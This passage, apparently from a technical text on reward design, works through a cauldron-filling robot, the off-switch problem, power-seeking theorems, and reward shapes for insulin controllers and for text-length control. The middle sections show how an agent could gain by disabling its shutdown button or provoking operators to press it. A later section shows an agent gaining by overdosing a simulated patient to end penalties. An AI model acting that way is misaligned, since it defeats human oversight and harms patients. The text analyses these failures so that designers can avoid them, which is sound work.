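| 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.9989 |
| 2 | 0.999999 | 0.002 | 0.997999 |

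The first check adds 0.0099 to the chance of success, almost ten times the penalty for checking. The second adds 0.000099, about a tenth of the penalty, so the robot checks only once. With a penalty of 0.02 it would not check at all, and with 0.00001 it would check twice. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the chance of success she would give up to avoid a check.

Penalizing checks does not discourage the robot from risking a flood. Suppose the robot has another method that also raises its chance of success by 0.0099 but might flood the workshop. If the penalty for a flood is 10, as in Soares's list, the method is worthwhile only if it causes a flood in fewer than about one in a thousand runs. If the method might kill someone, with a penalty of 1,000,000, the limit is about one in a hundred million. If the designer forgets to include a harm, the method is worthwhile however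 likely that harm is.

Since nobody can list every possible harm, Yudkowsky considers subtracting a general measure of the robot's impact on the world. One measure counts how many things the robot disturbs. This works until the robot learns that, because of gravity, every movement disturbs everything slightly, so every action carries the same penalty. Another measure is how far everything ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That gives the robot a reason to cancel even the good effects of its work. For example, a robot that cures cancer would score better if its patients still died and the death statistics stayed the same.

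Discounting can also limit effort, because it reduces the value of later success. With γ = 0.99, a 95 per cent chance of success at step 10 is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.859, while certain success at step 20 is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The robot therefore chooses the faster, riskier policy, and would do so if its chance of success were anything above 90.4 per cent.

If a check takes one step, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of checking once to 0.9899, just below the 0.990 for stopping immediately. A factor of 0.999 makes one check worthwhile but not two, much as the penalty of 0.001 does. But discounting penalises only delay, so it makes the robot more willing to splash water around if that gets the job done sooner. An agent that stopped at a good enough chance of success would need neither the penalty nor the discount, but it would no longer be maximising V.

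### Utility as the chance of hitting a target

Expected utility can be read as a probability of success even when the utility function has more than two values. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, start from a bounded utility function and rescale it so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. It then has the same mathematical form as a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no greater than x. They therefore treat U(x) as the probability that a random target T is no greater than x. If the target is independent of the actual outcome X, then

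E[U(X)] = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T)

Suppose a cook needs somewhere between 40 and 50 litres of water, with every amount equally likely, and extra water does no harm. Then U(45) = 0.5, because 45 litres has an even chance of being enough, and U(50) = 1. A robot that delivers 45 or 50 litres with equal probability has an expected utility of 0.75, which is also the probability that the cook has enough. If too much water is also bad, "X ≥ T" means that the outcome is at least as good as the target, not that it has at least as many litres.

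Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove an equivalent result for Savage's theory of choice, in which probabilities are the decision maker's own judgements. If a person follows Savage's axioms, her choices are consistent with both maximising expected utility and maximising the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

The target view is attractive in practice because a designer may find it easier to judge how likely 45 litres is to be enough than to say how much utility it has. The late parcel's value p came from the designer's indifference between gambles. On the target view, p is the probability that lateness turns out to be good enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest, among other readings, that the target is a threshold the decision maker knows only imperfectly, but they find none of their readings completely convincing.

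Expected utility can mislead when the independence requirement fails. Suppose the recipe needs at least 50 litres on hot days and 40 on cool days, and half the days are hot. Then U(40) = 0.5 and U(50) = 1. One robot delivers 50 litres on hot days and 40 on cool days, and another delivers 40 on hot days and 50 on cool days. Both have an expected utility of 0.75, but the first always delivers enough, while the second does so only half the time. Bordley and LiCalzi handle such cases by giving each condition its own target. In an MDP, the designer can add the weather to the state and let the reward depend on it.

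Simon's satisficing agent takes the first action that meets its target, whereas Bordley and LiCalzi's decision maker looks for the action most likely to meet it. If a designer replaces the 0/1 reward with a smooth curve that peaks at 50 litres, the target becomes uncertain, but the robot still tries to raise the probability of meeting it, so it is no easier to satisfy.

### The robot and its off switch

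If the robot goes too far, its operator might hope to switch it off. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she does so before it has added any water, its chance of success falls from 0.990 to 0.95 × 0.990 = 0.9405. Disabling the switch would restore the lost 0.0495, so the robot has reason to do so even if every action carries a penalty of 0.001. Soares borrows a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy milk takes the safer of two roads only because it cannot deliver the milk if it is destroyed. In Yudkowsky's version of the cauldron story, the broom builds more brooms in case something happens to it.

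The robot has an incentive to stay on only while switching it off would lower its chance of success. Once the water is certain to stay within the acceptable range, the robot gains nothing by remaining on.

The designer could try giving the robot a reward of 1 for suspending itself whenever someone presses the button. If suspending succeeds with probability 0.9999 and filling the cauldron with probability 0.990, the robot's expected reward is higher when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to provoke the operator into pressing it. To remove this reason, she can subtract 0.0099 from the reward for suspending, so that the expected reward is 0.990 in both cases. But then the robot has no reason to keep the button working. It would accept a software update that deletes the button's code, or build a helper that ignores the button. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that made a robot obey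 the button, leave the decision to its operator and keep the button working.

He also mentions restricting a system to domains that do not include its own shutdown. A tank controller that can only open and close a valve is already restricted this way, because none of its policies can affect its power switch.

### Do most rewards favour staying on?

The cauldron argument concerns one reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether something similar holds for most reward functions in a given environment. Suppose a robot can settle permanently into any of four states, one "off" and three that leave it running. Each state gives a different reward per step, and the robot maximises its average reward over an endless run, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. The four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off"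 has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

The theorem extends this count to other environments. It covers every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping its numbers between states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so most rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, moving towards a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most rewards therefore favour survival, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

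Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average optimal value from that state across many reward functions, excluding the starting state's reward and rescaling the rest. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such random numbers.

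More power does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one route leaves three final states within reach and the other only two of those three. The first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal two times out of three because the first is a detour for most rewards.

The theorem assumes a finite MDP, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. The cauldron robot's single reward of 1 would average to 0 over such a run, so the result applies to it only if the robot keeps receiving reward while the cauldron is full. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the optimality requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any procedure that chooses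 according to the expected utility of outcomes.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give enough weight to future rewards will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their work does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorem gives little support to fears of catastrophe. Power in Turner's sense is an ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it to help people. An agent that finds power useful may also limit what it does to get it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is less reassuring about the cauldron robot, which values only the water level.

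His second objection is that the count depends on how the designer describes the environment. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three other states where the agent could settle, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the assignments. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would treat all 97 states as much the same, counting states is weak evidence of whether they would avoid a single "off" state.

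Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own rewards, not swapped versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swapped versions that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. The cauldron robot's designer does not need to count reward functions, because the off-switch calculation uses the robot's actual reward.

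Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea for agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes. This description fits the cauldron robot well. He treats the agent's goals as unknown by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take the first, and may accept some risk to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it.

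In practice, one option rarely includes everything another offers. A robot that can buy either a better gauge or a faster pump gains different abilities from each, so its choice depends on its goal. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals, though he expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute control.

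## An insulin controller that must keep blood sugar within a range

An insulin controller has to keep blood sugar within a range day and night, so its designer usually assigns a reward to every sensor reading, instead of a single reward at the end of a run as with the cauldron robot. V adds up these rewards over time.

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which causes chronic illness, while too much makes it fall, which can lead to coma or death. An *artificial pancreas* consists of a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by a program that picks the dose. The sensor typically takes a reading every five minutes. The target band is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Few patients stay inside it all the time, so clinicians set goals for the share of time spent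 at different levels: more than 70 per cent in the band, less than 4 per cent below 70, less than 1 per cent below 54 and less than 25 per cent above 180.

In the MDP, the action is the insulin dose. The state needs some history because a meal or a dose affects glucose for hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave their agent the last four hours of readings and doses. The designer chooses the reward function, and researchers have tried several shapes for it. The studies below tested the resulting controllers in simulation, not on real patients.

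### Four shapes for the reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a reading inside the range and 0 for a reading outside it. With this reward, a policy that keeps glucose in range for a fraction f of the time has an average value of f/(1 − γ), as Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*. If γ = 0.99, a value of 70 means 70 per cent time in range. That discount factor gives the agent a horizon of about eight hours, close to the longest time that a meal or a dose affects glucose.

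A designer can keep the plateau and replace the cliff at each edge with a slope. A general tool for this is the tolerance function in a software package for simulated control tasks, which Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) present in *dm_control*. The function takes a measurement, a lower and an upper bound, and a margin. Between the bounds it returns 1. Outside them, with the default settings, it returns

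reward = 0.1^((d/m)²)

where d is the distance to the nearest bound and m is the margin. The reward is 0.1 at a distance of one margin and fades towards 0 beyond that. A margin of 0 gives back the 1/0 reward, equal bounds turn the plateau into a peak, and an infinite bound makes the band one-sided.

The function uses the same margin on both sides of the range. With bounds of 70 and 180 and a margin of 40, readings of 50 and 200 therefore both score 0.56, although 50 is far more dangerous. A designer can fix this by multiplying two one-sided functions, for example with a margin of 15 below 70 and 100 above 180. A reading of 50 then scores 0.02 and a reading of 200 scores 0.91.

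In 2025, researchers used a similar pair of numbers in rewards for controlling the plasma in DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. The designer sets a "good" distance from the target, where the reward is near its maximum, and a "bad" distance, where it is near its minimum. The designer can choose both distances based on what the machine tolerates, without thinking in units of reward.

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that peaks at the midpoint of the band instead of staying flat across it. The reward is 100 at 125 mg/dL and slopes down to 0 at 70 and at 180. Outside the band, it falls by 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and by 2 points for each mg/dL above 180.

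Fox and colleagues use an asymmetric risk curve from earlier diabetes research, and make the reward the negative of the risk. For a reading b,

risk(b) = 10 × [3.35506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This is 0 at about 139 mg/dL and about 22 at both 70 and 280, close to the 25 that Fox and colleagues state for those two readings. (The formula printed in their paper has a misplaced bracket and gives much larger numbers.)

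| Glucose (mg/dL) | 1 inside, 0 outside | Plateau, margin of 40 | Peak at 125 | Risk curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0.56 | −140 | −50 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −18 |
| 125 | 1 | 1 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 175 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −2.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.56 | −40 | −6 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.00 | −240 | −27 |

The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. The 1/0 reward and the plateau treat all readings in the band alike, as the clinical target does. The peak also rewards staying in the band but, like the delivery reward that peaked at one o'clock, it adds a preference among readings inside it. Moving from 150 to 125 gains 45 points, slightly more than the 40 for moving from 200 to 180. An agent with this reward therefore has about as much incentive to adjust acceptable readings as to correct mildly high ones.

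The risk curve assigns three times as much risk to a reading of 75, which is acceptable, as to a reading of 200, which is not. As a translation of "between 70 and 180", it therefore fails even range realisation. It may still be the better reward. Glucose can drop quickly when insulin arrives without a meal, and the sensor is noisy, so a controller that keeps glucose near 75 risks letting it fall below 70. The designer who wrote "70 to 180" probably wanted some distance from the lower limit but didn't say so.

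### Which shapes worked in simulation

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four reward schemes on a simulated adult whose pump could deliver insulin and also glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Every scheme gave 1 for readings from 90 to 140 and 0.1 for the rest of the band. They differed only outside it:

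| Scheme | 30 to 70 mg/dL | 180 to 300 mg/dL | Below 30 or above 300 | Time in range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 75% |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 88% |
| 3 | −0.5 at 70, sloping to −1 at 30 | −0.5 at 180, sloping to −1 at 300 | −1 | 86% |
| 4 | −0.6 at 70, sloping to −1 at 30 | −0.4 at 180, sloping to −1 at 300 | −1 | 93% |

Zhu and colleagues shrank the penalties to make training more stable, and this produced the largest gain, 13 points. Adding slopes then lowered the score by 2 points, and shifting the slopes by at most 0.1 raised it by 7. Such a small shift is unlikely to have changed the best policy that much. The differences probably depend more on how well the agent learned than on what V rewarded, and some may be due to chance, since each scheme has only one score and no measure of spread. With the fourth scheme and both hormones, the final controllers kept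 ten virtual adults in range 86 per cent of the time and ten virtual adolescents 79 per cent.

Beolet and colleagues trained agents on 6.9 million recorded steps from 100 patients who used a commercial artificial pancreas, without trying out doses on anyone. They then compared the resulting policies in a simulator. They found that the 1/0 reward gave too little information at high glucose, and some agents trained on it could not bring glucose down after meals.

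Under the 1/0 reward, the optimal policy still corrects high glucose promptly. Suppose glucose is at 300, and a strong response brings it back into the band in two hours and a weak one in three, after which it stays there. With γ = 0.99, the strong response has a value of 79 and the weak one 70. But the agent has to discover this from two or three hours of zero rewards, during which it chooses dozens of doses and sees no difference between them. With Zhu's fourth scheme, a fall from 300 to 290 immediately improves the reward by 0.05. The 1/0 reward therefore fails at the last step from intention to behaviour, where the agent has to learn the policy that maximises V.

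Beolet and colleagues trained their later, personalised agents on the reward from Zhu and colleagues, but kept the 1/0 reward for evaluation. They used it to fit a second value function to the records, so that they could estimate a new policy's time in range without running a simulator. They caution that such estimates are better for ranking policies than for measuring their performance. Their best general agent reached 74 per cent time in range in the simulator, compared with 70 per cent for the policy that generated the records.

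Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target level, but chose the risk curve because it led to fewer lows. They tested their agent on 30 simulated patients against a conventional controller that reacts to how far glucose is from a set point, for how long, and how fast it is changing. When neither received meal information, glucose was below 70 for a median of 0.7 per cent of the time with the agent and 2.0 per cent with the conventional controller. It was above 180 slightly more of the time with the agent (26 per cent against 25), and time in range was almost the same (73 per cent against 72). The researchers had tuned the conventional controller to minimise the same risk, so the comparison suggests that their agent optimises the curve better, but does not show how much the curve itself contributed.

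### Ending the run to stop the penalties

A reward that is never positive has a trap in it, which Fox and colleagues noticed and repaired. Suppose every step costs 1 and γ = 0.99. A run that continues indefinitely has a return of

−(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100

A run that stops after 20 steps has a return of −(1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01, or about −18. Stopping early gives a higher V than continuing. In this simulator a run stops early when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL, so the policy that maximises V gives the simulated patient a massive overdose.

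A penalty for stopping removes the incentive if it is large enough. Let each step cost c, and let a penalty P arrive when the run stops after T steps. The two returns are

stopping: −c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀP

continuing: −c/(1 − γ)

Continuing is better than ending the run when the penalty P for ending exceeds c/(1 − γ). This threshold doesn't depend on the stopping time T, so the same penalty works for early and late endings. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 100. If it were only 50, a run that ended after 20 steps would have a return of about −59, which is better than the −100 from continuing indefinitely.

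Fox and colleagues set the penalty at 100,000. Their sensor reads from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and over that range the risk is at most about 75 per step. A penalty of 7,500 would be enough even for an agent that expects the worst reading at every future step, and theirs is about 13 times that. For a well-controlled patient with an average risk of 6.5, a penalty of 650 would be enough.

The incentive to end an episode through a fatal low is strongest early in training. An agent that reaches a fatal low in 20 steps accumulates at most about 1,400 in risk. An untrained agent whose readings average a risk of 30 would accumulate 3,000 by continuing, so it gains by stopping. Once it has learned to keep the average near 6.5, continuing adds only 650, and a route through very low glucose may well add more than that. On six simulated patients, adding the penalty cut the share of ten-day test runs with a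 catastrophic low from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

When they adapted a trained controller to a new patient, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. This does a similar job. Adding a constant k to each step raises the return of a run of T steps by

k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = k/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × k/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every run. The second is a penalty of k/(1 − γ) applied when the run stops. Adding 100 per step with γ = 0.99 is therefore equivalent to a stopping penalty of 10,000. If every run has the same length T, the constant doesn't change how policies rank.

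The adapted controllers had catastrophic lows in 0.22 per cent of test runs, compared with 0.07 per cent for those trained from scratch. The adapted controllers' implicit penalty was a tenth as large, which may have contributed. But they also trained on much less data from each patient, and Fox and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can protect a patient, but in a task that is supposed to end, it can give the agent a reason not to finish. If the delivery van got 1 for delivering the parcel and an extra 0.1 for every step on the way, it could collect 10 by driving around forever. Rewards from the tolerance function can cause a milder version of this problem. They are never negative, so an agent cannot gain by stopping early, but it may gain by delaying an ending that the designer wants.

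Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) set a different stopping penalty in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*. They end the run as soon as glucose leaves the range of 70 to 200 mg/dL and give a penalty of 100, compared with 1 for a step on which glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising. If γ were 0.99 and every step had a penalty of 1, the stopping penalty would exactly equal the total discounted penalty for continuing forever. Basu and colleagues also penalize insulin use, because large doses can make a patient resistant to it. Fox and colleagues left insulin out of their reward and name possible overuse as a limitation.

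*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) sets the penalty for stopping early at 2 points for every remaining step. A day has 288 steps, so the penalty for stopping at step 20 is 536 points. Under the paper's reward, an agent that does nothing loses at most a little over 2 points per step, when glucose is near 600. The penalty therefore makes stopping worse than doing nothing in almost every situation. It shrinks as the day runs out, and so does the incentive to stop.

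### The price of a dangerous low

V adds up rewards over time, so an agent can make up for a bad reading with enough good ones. Suppose that on one day a patient spends 15 minutes at 50 mg/dL, which counts as severely low, and the rest at 125. On another day she spends some time at 200, mildly high, and the rest at 125. Ignoring discounting and any rewards for other things, each reward function implies a length of time at 200 that makes the two days equally good:

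| Reward | Time at 200 that equals 15 minutes at 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 inside, 0 outside | 15 minutes |
| Zhu's fourth scheme | 18 minutes |
| Peak at 125 | 26 minutes |
| Risk curve | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Under the peaked reward, an agent would accept 15 minutes at a blood sugar of 50 to avoid 30 minutes at 200. A doctor probably would not. Much of the loss at either level is the 100 points that the patient would have earned at 125, so the total losses are less asymmetric than the slopes of 7 and 2.

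The clinical goals set a separate limit for each kind of bad reading, and a single sum can't enforce separate limits. A policy with 90 per cent of time in range, 8 per cent below and 2 per cent above fails the goals, because the limit for time below range is 4 per cent. A policy with 80 per cent in range, 1 per cent below and 19 per cent above meets them, but the 1/0 reward ranks it lower. The study by Fox and colleagues contains a less extreme example. A conventional controller that was told about meals had 76.5 per cent of time in range and 3.2 per cent below 70, while the learned controller, which was not told about meals, had 72.7 and 0.7 per cent. The conventional controller is better by time in range, but the learned one has a lower median risk, 6.5 against 8.3.

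If the penalty for lows is raised, an agent needs a larger benefit before it will risk one, but it will still make the trade. Even with the penalty of 100,000 for a catastrophic low, an agent would accept about a one in a thousand chance of an immediate fatal low in return for lowering the average risk by 1 point over a long run, which is worth 100. The floors on separate totals that Miura studied are closer in form to the clinical goals, because a surplus in one total cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

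Fox and colleagues got much of their safety from a rule of that kind, outside the reward. Training is unstable, so they had to choose which of many saved versions of each controller to use. When they used the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in a catastrophic low. When they used the version with the lowest average risk on a ten-day trial, nearly a fifth did, because a version can have a low average risk and still let glucose fall dangerously low. When they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 in the trial, and then chose the one with the lowest average risk, only 0.07 per cent did.

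Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. Fox and colleagues saw 20 catastrophic lows in 9,000 ten-day runs of the adapted controllers, but none in the first five sets of random conditions, even though those sets covered more than 12 years of simulated time.

### Patients the controller has not met

A reward that works for the patient an agent trained on can still produce a policy that fails on other patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng built a testbed with simulated patients who have type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Their reward uses forecasts rather than the current reading alone. A simple model predicts blood sugar over the next two hours, once with the agent's proposed action and once with no action, and the reward is the difference in risk between the two predictions. The agent is therefore not penalized for a rise after a meal that no dose could have prevented.

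The researchers trained eight safety algorithms, which maximise reward while holding a separate cost below a limit. Each agent learned on one patient from an age group and then treated nine others. Seven of the algorithms kept blood sugar in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time for the training patients but only 74 to 78 per cent for the new ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth averaged less than 40 per cent for both groups. The reward function was the same for all patients, but the transition probabilities were different, so policies with a high V in training were no longer good for the new patients.

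Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield" that checks the agent's preferred actions. A more accurate model forecasts glucose for each action, and the shield lowers the score of any action whose forecast goes too high or falls below 80 mg/dL. The real lower limit is 70 mg/dL, and the extra 10 allows for forecasting error. For example, if the model overestimates future glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 5 per cent of cases, an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with at least 95 per cent probability over the forecast period. The shield raised time in range by 6 points on average in type 1 diabetes, and by about 14 points for two of the algorithms in type 2 patients with pumps. It helped little when the underlying controller was poor, because it can only choose among actions that the controller proposes.

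GUIDE, from the same year, replaces the standard physiological simulator with a model of each patient, trained on the records of 25 adults. Once an hour, the agent advises the patient to eat, inject insulin or do nothing. The best of five methods kept blood sugar in range 85.5 per cent of the time and below 70 mg/dL 0.5 per cent of the time. In the patients' own records, the figures are 77.4 and 1.4 per cent.

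There are reasons to discount that improvement. The simulated patients follow all advice exactly. An agent that acted at random also reached 62 per cent, and its simulated glucose varied by 21 per cent of the mean, against 29 per cent for the real patients, so the learned models probably understate how much glucose varies. Khamesian and colleagues present the historical figures as context, not as a fair comparison. All five methods used the same reward, so the result does not show whether a reward with a peak is better than one with a plateau.

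### Text of a requested length

Developers who train language models to write to a requested length choose between the same reward shapes. If a user asks for about 500 words, a plateau might give full reward for anything from 450 to 550 words and less outside that range. A sloped reward subtracts a little for each word above or below 500.

The slope lets the model learn from answers of any length, including a first attempt of 2,000 words. It also rewards differences in length that don't matter to the user. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each word above or below the target subtracts 0.001. An answer that is complete at 460 words loses 0.04, so the model gains by adding 40 words of filler. It also gains by running 200 words over the target whenever the extra explanation raises its chance of being correct by more than 20 percentage points. The designer sets this tradeoff by choosing 0.001,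 just as the designer of a glucose reward chooses how heavily to penalize low blood sugar.

With a plateau, the length can depend on the content within the band. But if another part of the reward favours longer text, such as a quality score that rises with detail, the model will write close to 550 words every time. A plateau that drops straight to 0 also has the weakness that Beolet and colleagues found at high glucose, since a model that writes 2,000 words gets no credit for cutting down to 1,000. A flat band with long slopes outside it avoids padding and rewards such cuts, although the model may still write close to the upper limit.

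## A game player asked for a particular final score

A single glucose reading is either in or out of range, but when the range applies to the total of a whole run, no single step is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. For example, a designer might want an agent to collect exactly three apples, or to finish the video game Pong two points ahead. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) use both examples in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, and argue that standard reinforcement learning is unwieldy for such tasks because it is suited to doing something as much as possible.

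### Two or three coins

Suppose a designer wants an agent to finish a game holding two or three coins. The agent first opens a chest, which holds one coin or three with equal probability. At a door, it can then take one more coin or leave without it.

| Coins in the chest | Total if it takes the last coin | Total if it leaves the last coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 (acceptable) | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 (acceptable) |

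The right action at the door depends on what was in the chest. If the state is only the agent's location, a policy must take the coin with the same probability q whatever the chest held. Its chance of success is then 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q.

As in Alice's two-state world, no reward on the original state can fix this, because the reward for taking the last coin can't depend on what was in the chest. V can't depend on it either. Under the policy that always takes the coin, the chance of success at the door is 1 after a small chest and 0 after a large one, but a single V(door) can only average the two.

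A limit on the expected total, like Miura's floors, would not detect the failure either. Always taking the coin gives an expected total of 3, and always leaving it gives 2. Both averages are within the range, but under each policy the actual total falls outside it in half of the games.

### Adding the total to the state

The agent needs to know how many coins it has. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott introduced a way to record this for a risk management problem that aimed to improve the average of the worst outcomes. Pires and colleagues call the record the *stock*, c, and the state becomes the pair (s, c).

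Without discounting, the stock simply grows by each reward, so c′ = c + r. The designer chooses where it starts. If it starts at −2, the agent reaches the door with a stock of −1 after a small chest and +1 after a large one, and it succeeds if it finishes with a stock of 0 or 1. Let V(s, c) be the best chance of success from there. It is 1 at the end of the game if c is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. Before the end,

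V(s, c) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, c + r)

The Bellman equation still applies when the stock is added to the state. At the door with a stock of −1, taking the coin is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. With a stock of +1, the values are reversed. The value at the start is therefore 1, twice what any policy without the stock can achieve.

Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use the same device for the probability that a total stays at or below a threshold. They record the "remaining goal", the threshold minus the rewards so far. As with the cauldron robot, a final reward of 1 or 0 makes V equal to the probability, but here the agent minimises it.

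With discounting, the update is

c′ = (c + r)/γ

The stock behaves like a debt that grows with interest. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent needs a discounted total of 1, so its stock starts at −1. If it waits for a step without any reward, its stock becomes −2. A reward on the next step counts only half, so the agent now needs 2 to make up the missing 1. If Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, then

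c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

The left side is the final outcome measured from the target. The right side uses only the present stock and future rewards, apart from the factor γᵗ. If that factor doesn't affect which outcomes the designer prefers, the agent doesn't need to remember the time or the rest of its history. Under conditions that Pires and colleagues give, a *stationary* policy, which always does the same thing in the same (s, c), can then do as well as one that remembers everything.

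The enlarged state space can be much bigger than the original. Xia and Pan warn that the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the length of the run. If each of ten steps brings 0 or 1 coin, there are only 11 possible totals without discounting. With γ = 0.5, each step's coin has a different weight, so there are 1,024.

### Goals as functions of the final total

Let x = c₀ + G₀ be the final outcome minus the target. The designer states her goal as a function f(x), and the agent maximises the average of f. Pires and colleagues list several such functions, which can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the target is 3 coins, there is no discounting, and the agent can choose among three policies. Policy A always finishes with 2 coins. Policy B finishes with 3 coins 70 per cent of the time and with none otherwise. Policy C always finishes with 10 coins.

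| Goal | f(x) | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest expected total | x | −1 | −0.9 | 7 | C |
| Smallest expected shortfall | x if x < 0, otherwise 0 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | C |
| Smallest expected distance | −\|x\| | −1 | −0.9 | −7 | B |
| Smallest expected squared distance | −x² | −1 | −2.7 | −49 | A |
| Best chance of more than 3 | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |

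The two distance goals rank A and B differently because squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. The designer could have meant either goal by "as close to three as possible."

For a closed interval from g₁ to g₂, Pires and colleagues score a return G by how far it falls outside:

f = −max(g₁ − G, 0) − max(G − g₂, 0)

With a range of two to three coins, totals of 2 and 3 score 0, totals of 1 and 4 score −1, and a total of 10 scores −7. Policy A now has a perfect score, the best of the three. The average of f is 0 exactly when the agent is certain to finish in the range, so if some policy can guarantee a total in the range, maximising that average will find one.

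If no policy can guarantee a final score in the range, this function may not give the designer what she wants. It gives an average value of −1 to a policy that always finishes with 4 coins, and −1.4 to one that finishes with 3 coins 80 per cent of the time and with 10 otherwise. The agent would choose the first policy, even though it never lands in the range and the second usually does. A designer who cares only about the chance of success should use the 1/0 function from the coin game.

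With discounting, the interval function needs two stocks, one starting at −g₁ and the other at −g₂. Both receive the same rewards, and the gap between them grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. A single stock with a band of fixed width would be wrong, because later coins count for less and so more of them fit inside the band.

A designer who doesn't know what target to set might ask for the highest total that the agent misses in only the worst 5 per cent of runs. Xia and Pan find it by repeatedly improving a policy. They calculate the current policy's 5 per cent mark, then look for the policy with the smallest chance of ending at or below that mark. If that chance is less than 5 per cent, the new policy has a higher mark, and they repeat the steps with it. Otherwise the current policy is the best. They prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds.

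### Planning with whole distributions

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state. *Distributional dynamic programming*, the method that Pires and colleagues develop, stores the whole probability distribution of the remaining return for each (s, c). Each round of its simplest version has three steps:

1. For each action, combine the next reward with the stored distribution for the next state and stock.
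2. Add the present stock to every possible return and calculate the average of f.
3. Store the distribution that belongs to the best action.

If every run has a limited length, the result is optimal after that many rounds, provided the goal meets two conditions. For endless runs with discounting, the goal must also meet a third condition.

*Indifference to mixtures* means that if plan A is at least as good as plan B from every state and stock, it is still at least as good when the starting state and stock are chosen at random. Any goal that averages some f satisfies this. A designer who wants two coins in half of the games and three in the other half violates it, because always getting two and always getting three are equally far from what she wants, but an equal mixture of them is exactly what she wants.

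*Indifference to the discount* means that shrinking all outcomes by γ never reverses a preference. For an average of f, this amounts to

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

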